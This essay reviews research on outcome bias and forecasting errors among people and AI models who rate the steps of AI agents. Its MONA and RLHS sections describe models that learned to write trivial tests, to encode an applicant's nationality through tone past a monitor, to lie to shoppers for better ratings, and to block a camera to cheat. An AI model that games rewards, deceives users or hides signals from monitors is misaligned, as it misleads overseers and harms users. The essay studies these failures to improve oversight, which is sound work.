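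Raters who picture only the most likely result underrate long shots and overrate steps that usually work. Someone who pictures the bypass patient recovering imagines 15 more years of life, whether the risk of death is 8% or 40%. At 40%, recovery would still be the most likely result, but surgery would give an expected 0.6 × 15 = 9 years, fewer than the 10 years without it. Similarly, a command with a 5% chance of deleting a customer's files looks harmless to such a rater.

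In these examples soundness and the forecast share a scale, so a correct forecast does no damage. Often, though, raters have to say how close a step came to the best one available. Then even a perfect forecast can distort the rating, as in this invented pair of medical decisions:

| Decision | Soundness | Expected result | Rating if w = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best treatment for a patient who will probably die | 100 | 20 | 60 |
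| Wrong painkiller for a sprain that will heal anyway | 40 | 95 | 67.5 |

The rater has forecast both cases correctly but still rates the careless prescription above the best possible treatment, because the forecasts mostly reflect how ill each patient was before the physician acted. An excellent step by an agent in a task it has already ruined would be rated too low for the same reason. Raters would avoid most of this error if they asked how much the step changes the prospects instead of how good the prospects are.

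### Why luck averages out and a shared error does not

Suppose two raters each score the search with a 40% chance of finding the cause in 100 separate tasks. One knows the results and scores only by them, giving 100 when the search finds the cause and 0 when it doesn't. The other doesn't know the results, imagines the most likely one, which is failure, and gives 0 every time.

The rater who follows results is unfair to every step, since none gets the correct score of 40. But about 40 of the 100 searches will succeed, so the average rating will be close to 40, and the search will be rated above the patch. The average typically differs from 40 by about 49 points after one task, 15 after ten and 5 after a hundred. The blind rater's average stays at 0 no matter how many tasks there are.

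Averaging over many tasks doesn't make outcome bias harmless, because someone who faces a single review gets no benefit from it. It also works only if luck on one task is independent of luck on the others and the rater adds as much for a success as they deduct for a failure. A rater who deducts more for failures will underrate risky steps, however many tasks there are.

Adding raters helps only so far as they make different mistakes. If s is the typical error of one rater, r is the correlation between any two raters' errors and n is the number of raters, then

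```
typical error of the average = s × √( r + (1 − r) / n )
```

With a typical error of 20 points for each rater, this gives:

| Number of raters | Unrelated errors (r = 0) | Partly shared errors (r = 0.25) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 20 |
| 10 | 6.3 | 11.4 |
| 100 | 2.0 | 10.1 |

Even a modest correlation stops the typical error from falling below 10 points. Fischhoff described the same problem among analysts in *For Those Condemned to Study the Past* (1980). Separate groups of analysts, often recommended to institutions that fear surprises, may in practice duplicate each other because the analysts share misconceptions. A devil's advocate may fail too, since the advocate tends to give in to the group or become an outcast.

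A shared forecasting error becomes visible if the raters wrote down their forecasts and the results arrive. Anyone can then see, for example, that the raters expected nothing from searches that succeed 40% of the time. But if they gave only a rating, a low score looks like a judgment that the step was unsound.

### Answering an easier question

Attribute substitution, a term from Daniel Kahneman and Shane Frederick, could explain why a rater who is asked whether a step is sound might instead rate the result they imagine. People who face a hard question often answer an easier one that comes to mind more readily, without noticing the switch.

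The idea grew out of Kahneman's earlier work with Amos Tversky. *On the Psychology of Prediction* (1972) proposed that people predict by "representativeness", choosing the outcome that best matches their impression of the case. Their studies of both untrained and statistically sophisticated people supported this. People who predict this way pay little or no attention to how common each outcome is or how accurate such predictions can be.

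Judging a plan by its resemblance to those of successful businesses can mislead. Suppose one new business in ten succeeds, and that 80% of the successful ones and 30% of the others began with an impressive plan. Out of 1,000 businesses, 80 successes and 270 failures had impressive plans. A business with an impressive plan therefore has an 80 in 350 chance of success, or about 23%. Someone who judges by resemblance would imagine it succeeding, even though failure is more likely.

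A step rater could make the same switch, judging whether a command looks like the work of an agent about to succeed, which is easy, instead of whether it is the best next move in a long task, which is hard. This is a conjecture, because Kahneman and Tversky studied predictions, not ratings of decisions. If it is right, raters would share the resulting errors, because people who learned their trade in the same places have similar ideas of what success looks like. Close agreement between raters would then be weak evidence that they were correct.

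### How imagining a result changes its odds

A rater who imagines an outcome may also come to think it more likely. Carroll (1978), in *The Effect of Imagining an Event on Expectations for the Event*, tested this before the 1976 American presidential election. In the first of two experiments, with 97 undergraduates, those who imagined Jimmy Carter winning thought a Carter victory more likely than did those who imagined Gerald Ford winning, although imagining a victory gave them no information about the election.

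Earlier researchers had found that explaining a hypothetical event makes it seem more likely, and thought this was because people build causal links to it. Carroll suggested a simpler cause, the availability heuristic, in which people judge an event's likelihood partly by how easily it comes to mind.

Imagining an event can affect behaviour as well as belief. In experiments by Gregory and colleagues, published in 1982, people who imagined winning a contest or being under arrest believed more strongly that it could happen to them. Homeowners who imagined enjoying cable television were more likely to subscribe when they later had the chance.

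Derek Koehler reviewed studies of this kind in *Explanation, Imagination, and Confidence in Judgment* (1991) and offered a broader explanation. To imagine or explain something, people temporarily assume that it is true and ask how well it fits the evidence. Meanwhile, they frame the problem around it, interpret the evidence in its light and look for information relevant to it, giving less attention to the alternatives. On this view, any task that makes people treat a possibility as true will raise their confidence in it. Hirt and Markman describe research suggesting that merely naming one future outcome for people to think about makes it seem more likely.

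In the model, picturing an ending can therefore change p as well as narrow it. In Fischhoff's 1975 experiments, being told that a result had happened roughly doubled the odds people gave it. If imagining the search's failure had the same effect, the probability of failure would rise from 60% to 75%. The search would then be worth 25 points instead of 40, and the patch would look better even to a rater who weighed both endings. Nobody has shown that imagining a result has so strong an effect, and a rater who has the correct odds in writing may resist it.

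*Considering Alternative Outcomes of Research* (Munnich, Adolfo and colleagues, 2023) describes a 1980 study by Anderson and colleagues in which people explained data suggesting either that taking risks makes firefighters better at their job or that it makes them worse. They went on believing whichever conclusion they had explained, even after the researchers told them the data were fake. A rater who has explained to themselves why a step will fail may likewise find it hard to give up that belief when a later step removes the danger.

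Raters tend to imagine longer stories when they judge steps in long tasks, and a story is true only if every part of it is true. If a rater imagines five events in a row, each with a 90% chance of following from the one before, the whole sequence has only a 59% chance (0.9⁵) of happening. In *For Those Condemned to Study the Past*, Fischhoff points out that, despite this arithmetic, added detail can make an event seem more likely by making it easier to picture.

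Imagining a second outcome helps some people. Munnich and colleagues describe a 2004 study by Hirt and colleagues on predictions of which team would win an NBA division. People who enjoy thinking hard were less biased towards the team in question if they had also considered another strong team winning. A weak team winning was harder to imagine, and considering it helped less. The benefit carried over to predictions about American football and about which television comedy would be judged best. In the case of the search, a rater can imagine the cause of the fault being found about as easily as it staying hidden, so they could reasonably do both.

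### Treating a future failure as a fact

Some organisations ask people to imagine a bad result. In a premortem, a technique that the psychologist Gary Klein made popular, a leader tells a team that its plan has failed spectacularly, and each member writes down every reason they can think of for the failure. The team then uses these reasons to strengthen the plan. Imagining that a future event has already happened is called prospective hindsight.

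The premortem has less research behind it than its reputation suggests. Collins, in *The premortem*, traces Klein's only citation to a 1989 study by Mitchell, Russo and Pennington. They found that people gave about 30% more reasons for a possible future event when they imagined that it had certainly happened than when they considered that it might. They did not check whether the reasons were any good, but Klein described the finding as a 30% increase in the ability to *correctly* identify reasons for future outcomes.

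Later studies compared the premortem with other methods. In 2010, Veinott and colleagues had 178 university students each use one of five approaches to assess a plan for a lockdown during an H1N1 influenza outbreak. The premortem, in which students imagined that the plan had already failed, lowered confidence in it about twice as much as listing pros and cons, or cons alone. After the students thought of solutions, confidence recovered most in the premortem group.

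A fall in confidence is an improvement only if people were too confident before. A 2016 experiment by Gallop and Bischoff is more useful because it measured the quality of the risks people found. They put 101 experienced programme managers and engineers into teams of four to six and gave each team 45 minutes to find the risks in adding a new fuse to a torpedo. Some teams brainstormed and others held a premortem. A panel of senior academics scored each list without knowing which technique the team had used. The premortem teams identified more risks that were both creative and plausible. They also more often named the rare, disastrous problems that people had missed in the real project behind the exercise.

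Imagining a failure as certain can help people find faults, but it is a poor way to set a score. People holding a premortem want a long list of dangers and can still change the plan, whereas a rater has to weigh each danger by its probability. If a rater imagines failure for every step, all the scores may fall together and leave the ranking intact. But some failures are easier to explain than others, so a rater could mark down a step with one vivid danger more than a step with several less vivid ones that add up to a greater risk.

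Imagining a failure also affects what people blame for it. Gandhi (2021), in *Problems with Premortems*, found that premortems reduced overconfidence but made people more inclined to blame their own future failures on things outside their control, such as the weather or bad luck, instead of their skill or effort. A rater judging someone else's step has no failure of their own to excuse, and might blame the person or system that took the step. Gandhi's study doesn't provide evidence on this, because its participants were judging their own prospects.

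### Supposed results and reported results

In *On the psychology of experimental surprises*, Slovic and Fischhoff (1977) compared people who only supposed a result of a scientific experiment with people who had been given one as fact. They were concerned about observers who hear of a finding, call it obvious and conclude that the research was a waste of money.

Slovic and Fischhoff had everyone in their study read how an experiment worked. One group then read what it had found, while the other considered the same finding as a possibility. Those told the finding as fact were less surprised by it and thought a repeat of the experiment more likely to give the same result. A first result is fair evidence about what a repeat will show, but it should have counted equally for both groups, since one knew it had happened and the other was asked to suppose it had. In their three experiments, the effect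 shrank but did not disappear when people had to consider how the research could have turned out differently.

The main finding held up in a larger test. In 2021, *Retrospective and prospective hindsight bias* repeated the first experiment with 608 people and found an average d of 0.40, nearly the same as the 0.39 that Guilbault and colleagues found for hindsight bias in general.

This is mildly encouraging for blind raters, because people can apparently consider a result without believing in it as firmly as those who know it happened. But the study had no group that thought about the experiment without a particular result in mind, so it can't show how much supposing a result raised people's confidence in it.

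Two experiments by Munnich and colleagues suggest that supposing a result can have nearly the same effect as knowing it. The experiments used short descriptions of four psychological studies, including one on whether early exposure to television delays children's language. One group of participants explained why a result might occur but did not know it was the real one. A second group knew the result was real and explained it, and a third read the result and a ready-made explanation. All participants then explained how the opposite might have happened.

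| Participants | Surprise at the real result | Expected chance that it would repeat |
|---|---|---|
| 112 online workers | Clear difference between groups for one study in four | No clear difference |
| 166 psychology students | No clear difference | Clear difference for one study in four |

The two experiments together included eight tests, so one or two clear differences are weak evidence. Munnich and colleagues suspect that explaining the opposite result removed the bias in people who knew the real one. Another explanation fits the other research on imagination. People who didn't know the real result had also just explained why it might happen, which may have made it seem more likely to them and brought their judgments closer to those of people who knew. An additional group that explained nothing would have helped to decide between these explanations.

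### Whether anyone has measured the bias

These experiments show that imagining an event can make it seem more likely, that people give more reasons for a failure when they treat it as certain, and that people often predict by resemblance. None of them tested whether a merely predicted result can cause outcome bias, so that two people who have the same facts and agree about the odds rate a decision differently because they imagine different results.

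In the closest design, Burns, Caruso and Bartels asked 472 people to imagine being the second player in a game where their money depended on the roll of a die. The first player chose from three dice, of which one mostly favoured the first player, one mostly favoured the second, and one favoured both equally. The researchers varied whether the game was in the past or the future and whether the result was good or bad. Because they supplied the result even for future games, the design can't show which result people would have imagined on their own.

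A predicted result may have a weaker effect than a known one. Roese and Vohs agree with Dawes that people fix on a single ending only in hindsight. If so, a rater looking ahead may keep several endings in mind and be less biased by any one of them. But a premortem shows that a simple instruction can make people treat the future as though it were the past, and a rater with many steps to score may find it quicker to picture one ending than to weigh several. The rater may also imagine what another step would have achieved, which could lower the score of a good step, just as news of a missed prize did in the gambles.

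The bypass case would be a good way to test whether imagining a result changes how people rate a decision. Every participant would read that 8% of patients die in the operation, and none would learn whether this patient survived. Some would first write a few lines describing the man's recovery, others would describe his death in surgery, and the rest would write nothing. All would then rate the decision and estimate how likely death had been. If those who had described a recovery gave higher ratings, imagining the result would have been enough to change the ratings. If the groups also gave the same estimates of the risk of death, the imagined result would have affected the ratings directly, as in the lower route of Baron and Hershey's diagram.

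It would be easier to let people rate the decision and then ask what outcome they had pictured, but the answers would be hard to interpret. Someone who already thought the operation was a mistake would probably picture the patient dying.

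## What the findings predict for people who rate AI steps

A rater can show outcome bias only if there is an outcome to know. Someone rating an AI system's steps may see how the attempt ended, or may be able to work it out with a short calculation. In other cases, such as when an agent has just begun a day-long task, the rater can't know the ending. The experiments on known results apply to people who see the ending, and probably to people who can easily infer it. For people who can't know it, the risk lies in their forecasts.

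### What the raters of mathematics knew

In the two best-known early collections of human step ratings, both from mathematics, the raters knew the correct answer. The raters in Uesato and colleagues' study had a worked solution, so they could tell from an attempt's last line whether it had succeeded. Lightman and colleagues withheld worked solutions so that raters wouldn't favour one method over another, but showed the correct final answer because it could help raters notice their own misunderstandings.

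Lightman and colleagues' raters could see the correct answer, which would not always reveal how an attempt would end, but often they could tell. In one problem, x/(3x − 7) = 2/5. Once the model has reached 5x = 6x − 14, the rater can see that the next line should give x = 14, the answer on the screen.

The selection of attempts also gave raters a clue to the outcome. To get more informative labels, the team mostly showed them attempts that its scoring model rated highly but that ended in a wrong answer. In the phase that supplied about 95% of the labels, only 13.2% of attempts ended correctly, so a rater who expected every attempt to fail would have been right about 87% of the time.

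Outcome bias is therefore a real possibility in both collections. It would probably resemble the bias van Sassen and colleagues found in supervisors, who criticised a trainee's reasoning more when the patient came to harm. Looking harder after a failure is partly justified in mathematics, because a chain of correct steps can't end in a wrong answer. A rater who knows the answer is wrong should keep looking until they find the mistake. The bias would cause rating errors in attempts that reached the right answer, where a rater may stop looking for mistakes too soon.

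Uesato and colleagues' figures are compatible with this prediction. To measure errors in reasoning, they had pairs of raters check solutions that had all reached the correct answer. For one model, both raters found a mistake in 4.8% of the solutions, and at least one did in 18.0%. Agreement on whether a solution was sound was .34, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. When raters had to find the first mistake in a mixture of successful and failed attempts, agreement was .915.

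Uesato and colleagues' explanation is that a wrong answer usually comes from one clear mistake, while errors in a solution with the right answer are subtler. The two tasks were also different, and this measure of agreement tends to be low when nearly all the solutions are sound. Some raters may also have checked less carefully when they saw the right answer, but the figures can't separate these causes. That would take an experiment in which people rate identical steps followed by different endings.

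In their written instructions, Lightman and colleagues asked raters to judge something close to decision quality. A step could earn the top mark even if it led in the wrong direction, as long as this wasn't immediately obvious and a smart person might have tried the step. Raters who know the answer may find this standard hard to apply, for the same reason that Fischhoff's students found it hard to disregard an ending they knew.

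On questions from recent science and mathematics exams, a scoring model trained on the labels picked a correct solution 72.9% of the time, compared with 63.8% for one trained only on final answers. This shows that the labels were useful, but not that they were free of outcome bias. The test checked only final answers, so the model's score would not have dropped if the final answer had influenced how people labelled the steps.

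A labeling rule, rather than the raters, introduced one distortion into Uesato and colleagues' data. Every step after the first major mistake counted as incorrect, even if it was a sensible way to recover. Lightman and colleagues mostly ended the task at the first bad step. Both choices leave little evidence about how people rate a good step after a mistake.

According to *LeanPRM* (2026), step labels still come mostly from human annotators or from the outcomes of sampled continuations. In the second method, a model finishes the problem many times from the same step, and the step's score depends on how often it succeeds. If four of ten continuations reach the right answer, the step might get 0.4. Averaging removes much of the luck that makes a single result misleading. But the score measures the chance of success from that step, so a false statement that the model usually corrects later will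 still score well.

### Scoring a step by its expected usefulness

Mathematics problems have an answer that researchers can show to raters or use for checking. Many agent tasks don't, at least when the rating has to happen. MONA, the training method from Farquhar and colleagues, is meant for this situation. It differs from ordinary reinforcement learning in what counts towards a step's score:

```
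ordinary training:  reward for this step + expected rewards for later steps
MONA:               reward for this step + overseer's approval
```

In MONA, approval is the overseer's estimate of how much the step improves the prospects for the rest of the task, so that forecast has a large weight by design.

In one of the experiments, a language model wrote tests for a program and then wrote the program. It earned a reward for tests that were correct, whether or not they covered the whole problem, and another reward if its program passed them. These invented figures show what the two methods encourage:

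| Tests the model writes | Reward for the tests | Later reward for the program | Score for the first step, ordinary training | Score for the first step, MONA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thorough | 1.0 | 0.6 | 1.6 | 1.0 |
| Trivial | 1.0 | 1.0 | 2.0 | 1.0 |

Only ordinary training favours the trivial tests. Under MONA both kinds score the same, and an overseer who noticed the trick could score the thorough tests higher.

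The real models behaved as this predicts. Farquhar and colleagues trained Gemini 1.5 Flash ten times with each method. Under ordinary training, the model learned to write tests that were very easy to pass, such as a set of tests with the same correct output. This version earned more reward than the MONA version but did worse on a separate set of thorough tests.

A second experiment used invented loan applications. The model first rewrote each application without the applicant's nationality, then decided from the rewritten text alone. The correct decision matched the applicant's cash flow in 70% of cases and nationality in all of them, so the model could decide much more accurately if its rewrite still signalled nationality. With ordinary training, it learned to do this through tone. It described a Welsh applicant's finances favourably and an English applicant's identical finances with more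 doubt, and a monitor that looked for mentions of nationality rarely flagged the rewrites. The model trained with MONA did about as well as a model can without using nationality.

Farquhar and colleagues then tried basing the approval score on results. A frozen copy of the model finished each task, and the score for its loan decision became the approval score for the rewritten application. The smuggling returned, because a slanted rewrite led the frozen copy to make the decisions that scored well. Farquhar and colleagues therefore insist on keeping results out of the approval score.

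This protects the score from results that the system has manipulated, but makes the overseer's forecast the main source of long-term guidance. Farquhar and colleagues tested the effect of poor forecasts in a small grid world, where an agent had to push one box into a hole and could cheat by blocking a camera and pushing in two. They added random noise to the approval score. With noisier scores, the agent did the job reliably only if it was also trained to look several steps ahead, but training it to look too far ahead brought the cheating back. Even with a lot of noise, the agent performed well without cheating under some settings.

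That is reassuring about raters who make random mistakes, but it is much weaker evidence about raters who all make the same mistake. The approval in these experiments also came from AI models or formulas, so the experiments provide no evidence about how well people forecast the value of a step.

In January 2025, Farquhar and colleagues advised developers not to use MONA on the systems of the time. They thought those systems were too weak for MONA's benefits to justify a possible loss of performance, and proposed it instead for future systems whose plans people can't reliably check.

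### Giving raters a simulated result

Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, take nearly the opposite approach. They show the rater a simulated result before asking for a rating because, they argue, an AI system can corrupt the rater's own forecast. They studied whole conversations with a chatbot, not single steps, but the same problem would also affect anyone who rates a step by what it seems likely to achieve.

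They distinguish two ways of valuing a conversation. Its foresight value is the average benefit the user expects, given what the user believes after talking to the chatbot. Its hindsight value is the average benefit in a simulation of the world that doesn't depend on what the chatbot said.

Their main test was a shopping task. The user needs a product with a certain feature, such as a television with 8K resolution, and has to ask the chatbot which products have it. The user scores 0 for buying nothing and −1 for buying something without the feature. The score for buying a suitable product is the lowest price of any suitable product divided by the price paid, so someone who pays $1,000 when $800 would have been enough scores 0.8.

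Suppose the chatbot says that the $1,000 television has 8K resolution, and the user is 90% sure this is true. The foresight value is 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × (−1) = 0.62. If the television doesn't have 8K, the hindsight value is −1. Training a chatbot on the user's immediate rating rewards the lie.

To train on hindsight instead, Liang and colleagues had a simulated user talk to the chatbot and decide what to buy. A language model then simulated the consequences, such as the user finding out whether the television had 8K resolution. The simulated user compared two of these experiences and chose the better one, and the chatbot learned from about 10,000 such choices. Satisfaction rose during training whether the ratings came before or after the consequences, but the real benefit to users rose only with the later ratings and fell below zero with the earlier ones.

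Liang and colleagues then tried both kinds of chatbot on 200 people, who rated the service before and after learning whether their purchase met the requirement.

| | Chatbot trained on immediate ratings | Chatbot trained on hindsight ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before the result (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the result (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Average benefit (−1 to 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |
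| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

People liked both chatbots equally at first, although one left its users worse off than if they had bought nothing. This is good evidence that raters can't always tell helpful advice from advice that only sounds helpful.

It is weaker evidence that raters in general should see results, because this shop was unusually favourable to hindsight. The chatbot could always see the full list of features, while the user couldn't, and luck had little effect on the result. Seeing that a television lacked 8K therefore let the rater check the advice in a way they otherwise couldn't, which is when a result is fair evidence.

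The list sometimes didn't specify the resolution, and luck would matter more in those cases. A chatbot might truthfully say that it doesn't know, and the user might buy anyway and be disappointed. A user who then gave an angry rating would be punishing honest advice, much as readers of the bypass case rated the physician lower when the patient died. Averaging over thousands of simulated purchases would remove this error only if raters rewarded good luck as much as they punished bad luck.

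Hindsight feedback also brings back the dependence on results that MONA removes. In discussing RLHS, Farquhar and colleagues point to their loan experiment, where scores based on a simulated ending taught the model to cheat again. They think it is safer to rate steps before their results are known and to use other methods against misleading steps. Liang and colleagues address a different concern. Their simulation of the product doesn't depend on the chatbot's claims, so lying about a television can't improve the simulated television. But a system that acts over many steps can also change the files, tests or summaries that determine how the simulation ends.

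The choice between judging by results and judging by forecasts depends on which is easier to corrupt. In the shop, the result was hard to fake and the forecast was easy to manipulate, so judging in hindsight worked well. In the loan task, the score rewarded using nationality, and paying more attention to results made things worse.

### Predictions for raters who can't see the ending

The first prediction is that raters will share forecasting errors, which hiring more raters won't remove. Liang and colleagues' human study gives mixed evidence. Among the roughly one hundred people who used the chatbot trained on immediate ratings, the average rating fell by more than a point after the result, so their errors clearly didn't cancel out. But the people who used the other chatbot showed no such fall. The shared error apparently came from what the first chatbot told its users rather than from a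 general habit of expecting too much. Step raters who all read the same misleading explanation could share an error in the same way.

The findings also predict that raters will reward persuasive steps as well as good ones. In the forecasting tournament, readers favoured long justifications even though they were no more accurate than short ones. In the shop study, immediate ratings of the chatbot trained on such ratings had no clear relationship to its real benefit. This is the most direct evidence for the prediction, although it comes from conversations in which the rater was also the customer.

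MONA doesn't prevent this. Farquhar and colleagues suggest that the system could explain each action before the overseer scores it, but add that this makes it easier to game a single step. An honest system's explanation may still help a rater understand an unusual step. Comparing ratings of the same steps with and without explanations would show whether explanations help raters more than they mislead them, as long as someone could later establish which steps were good.

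Raters can also be expected to undervalue unconventional steps, because they can't see where those lead. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of the 37th move that AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's Go-playing program, made in the second game of its 2016 match against Lee Sedol. The move looked like a blunder to top players, who understood only later that it was brilliant. An overseer scoring it at the time would have marked it down, and a system trained on such scores would be unlikely to learn it.

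The strength of this effect may depend on the question the overseer has to ask about each step. In the version that Farquhar and colleagues consider among the safest, overseers approve a step only if it would help them finish the task themselves. This rules out any plan that the overseer couldn't carry out. A looser version lets the overseer assume that the agent will continue by itself, which allows plans that people can recognise as good but couldn't have produced.

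The preference for conventional steps can also be deliberate. Lightman and colleagues told their raters to mark a step as bad if they would need pencil and paper to check it. That makes sense for training a system to explain itself clearly, but a correct leap and a wrong one could get the same mark. Neither these labels nor the MONA experiments show how often people reject an unusual step that would have worked. One famous move in Go can't show it either, because people remember the strange moves that turned out to be brilliant and forget the many that were bad.

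The last prediction is that people will rate steps better in simple tasks than in complex ones. Research on accountability supports this only weakly, because the combined analysis of nine experiments classified its tasks in a doubtful way. A more basic reason to expect it is that an agent's actions are harder to check than arithmetic. But steps in even simple tasks can be hard to rate. Uesato and colleagues asked 91 candidates to find the first mistake in solutions to school mathematics problems, and only 21 met the standard of at least three correct out of four.

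The MONA and RLHS experiments didn't compare raters on simple and complex tasks, so they can't show how complexity affects raters. Farquhar and colleagues advise developers to make steps small enough for the overseer to evaluate accurately. Smaller steps should be easier to understand, but their usefulness may be harder to judge because it depends more on what comes after them. For instance, a rater can easily confirm that an agent opened a particular file but may not know whether opening it was worthwhile.

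### Where the comparison may break down

Most participants in the psychology experiments were students or online volunteers who rated a few stories. Step raters get more training and more checks. Lightman and colleagues admitted only people who agreed with the researchers' labels at least 75% of the time on 30 test questions, then mixed more test questions into the work to detect anyone whose ratings got worse. Uesato and colleagues discarded the ratings of 4 of their 21 raters for low agreement.

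Practice of this kind may reduce some biases. Judges were good at setting aside what a police search had found, possibly because they often rule on searches before they happen. But agreement with approved labels only shows that raters share the researchers' standard. If the researchers knew the endings when they wrote those labels, or disliked unusual steps, screening raters by this agreement would select people with the same fault.

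The size of the steps also affects how well the findings apply. A bypass operation is a single decision with an uncertain outcome and a life at stake. Lightman and colleagues' raters labelled about eleven steps per solution, most of them plainly true or false, and a rater who can check a step directly has little need to predict how it will turn out. The findings should therefore apply best to steps with uncertain outcomes, such as choosing which of two possible faults to investigate first.

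Results and reasoning also agree more closely in mathematics than elsewhere. Uesato and colleagues trained a scoring model only on whether final answers were correct, yet its scores for single steps agreed with human step labels 85% of the time and with the final-answer labels it had learned from 77% of the time. They suspect that recognising a correct step was easier for the model than working out the answer. They warn that this may not hold in other fields, where bad behaviour can help produce a highly rated result. A rater who relies on results may therefore do little harm when judging arithmetic but considerable harm when judging customer service.

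Another difference is that an AI system in training changes in response to ratings, while the physician in the bypass story doesn't. This could make biases more harmful than the psychology suggests. Suppose that raters give persuasive steps 5 points too many out of 100, and that one step in ten is persuasive. The average error is half a point. If training on these ratings makes nine steps in ten persuasive, the average error grows to 4.5 points, although the raters are no more biased than before. The growing gap between satisfaction and real benefit in Liang and colleagues' training runs is an example. A laboratory measurement of a bias may therefore greatly understate the error that the bias causes after training.

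### AI models as raters

Developers can replace human raters with AI models, which have some of the same weaknesses but allow different remedies. Christian and Mazor (2026), in *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models*, gave two models yes-or-no decisions about people, such as whether to approve a loan. They compared each answer with the one the same model gave when the text left out the person's race and gender. The table shows the average distance between the two answers, measured in the logarithm of the odds of "yes":

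| Instruction to the model | Qwen2.5-7B | GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.34 | 3.85 |
| Ignore race and gender | 2.49 | 4.64 |
| Answer as if you didn't know them | 5.46 | 9.24 |

The instructions reduced some of the average differences between groups, but they moved the answers further from those of a model that had not been given the sensitive details. Letting the model put the question to a fresh copy of itself, with those details removed, did work. People have no such copy to ask. For an AI step rater, the equivalent would be to delete the ending and start again.

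Christian and Mazor also tested the influence of users' opinions, but not of known results. Jhang's (2026) design in *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments* comes closer to testing the latter and uses newer models such as GPT-6.1 Sol. The models estimate how likely an event is before being told whether it happened. In other runs, they are told that it happened and must reconstruct the earlier estimate, with or without an instruction to set the outcome aside. This separates hindsight bias from the effect of the instruction, as Fischhoff's second experiment tried to do with students. The design measures only likelihood estimates, so it would need another question about the quality of a decision to test for outcome bias.

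Deleting the outcome from the text won't hide it from an AI rater that learned it in training. In *HindsightBench*, Jia (2026) gave 15 models American economic data from past months and asked for market forecasts. Adding the date made all six of the tested models from 2026 more pessimistic about crisis months relative to calm ones. When Jia attached false dates, the pessimism followed the false date, so the models were evidently using what they knew about the period. An AI rater that scores an investment agent on data from September 2008 may therefore know roughly what happened next, even if the text leaves it out.

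When a model can't know about an event, the remaining problem is its forecast. In *OptimismBench*, Cho and Koshiyama (2026) asked 16 models how likely various plans were to succeed and, separately, how likely they were to fail. The two figures should add up to 100%, but for 14 models the total averaged 4.2 to 16.6 points too high, depending on the model. It was 5.1 points too low for Claude Opus 4.6 and 7.7 points too low for Claude Sonnet 4.6.

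These totals can't show whether a model is optimistic or pessimistic, although Cho and Koshiyama call the 14 models optimistic and the other two pessimistic. A model that gave an even bet an 80% chance of success and a 20% chance of failure would be far too optimistic, but its figures would still add up to 100%. The totals do show that a model's forecast, like a person's, can depend on whether it is asked about success or failure. An AI rater might therefore score a step differently when asked whether the step will help than when asked whether it will fail.

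Every copy of a model is likely to share its bias, so asking the same model many times won't remove it. GPT-5.4's estimates were 10 points too high overall, and warning it about optimism lowered them by only 3.6 points. But when a scenario stated the odds, all the models repeated them correctly and the discrepancy disappeared. Where records of similar steps exist, developers could tell an AI rater the success rate.
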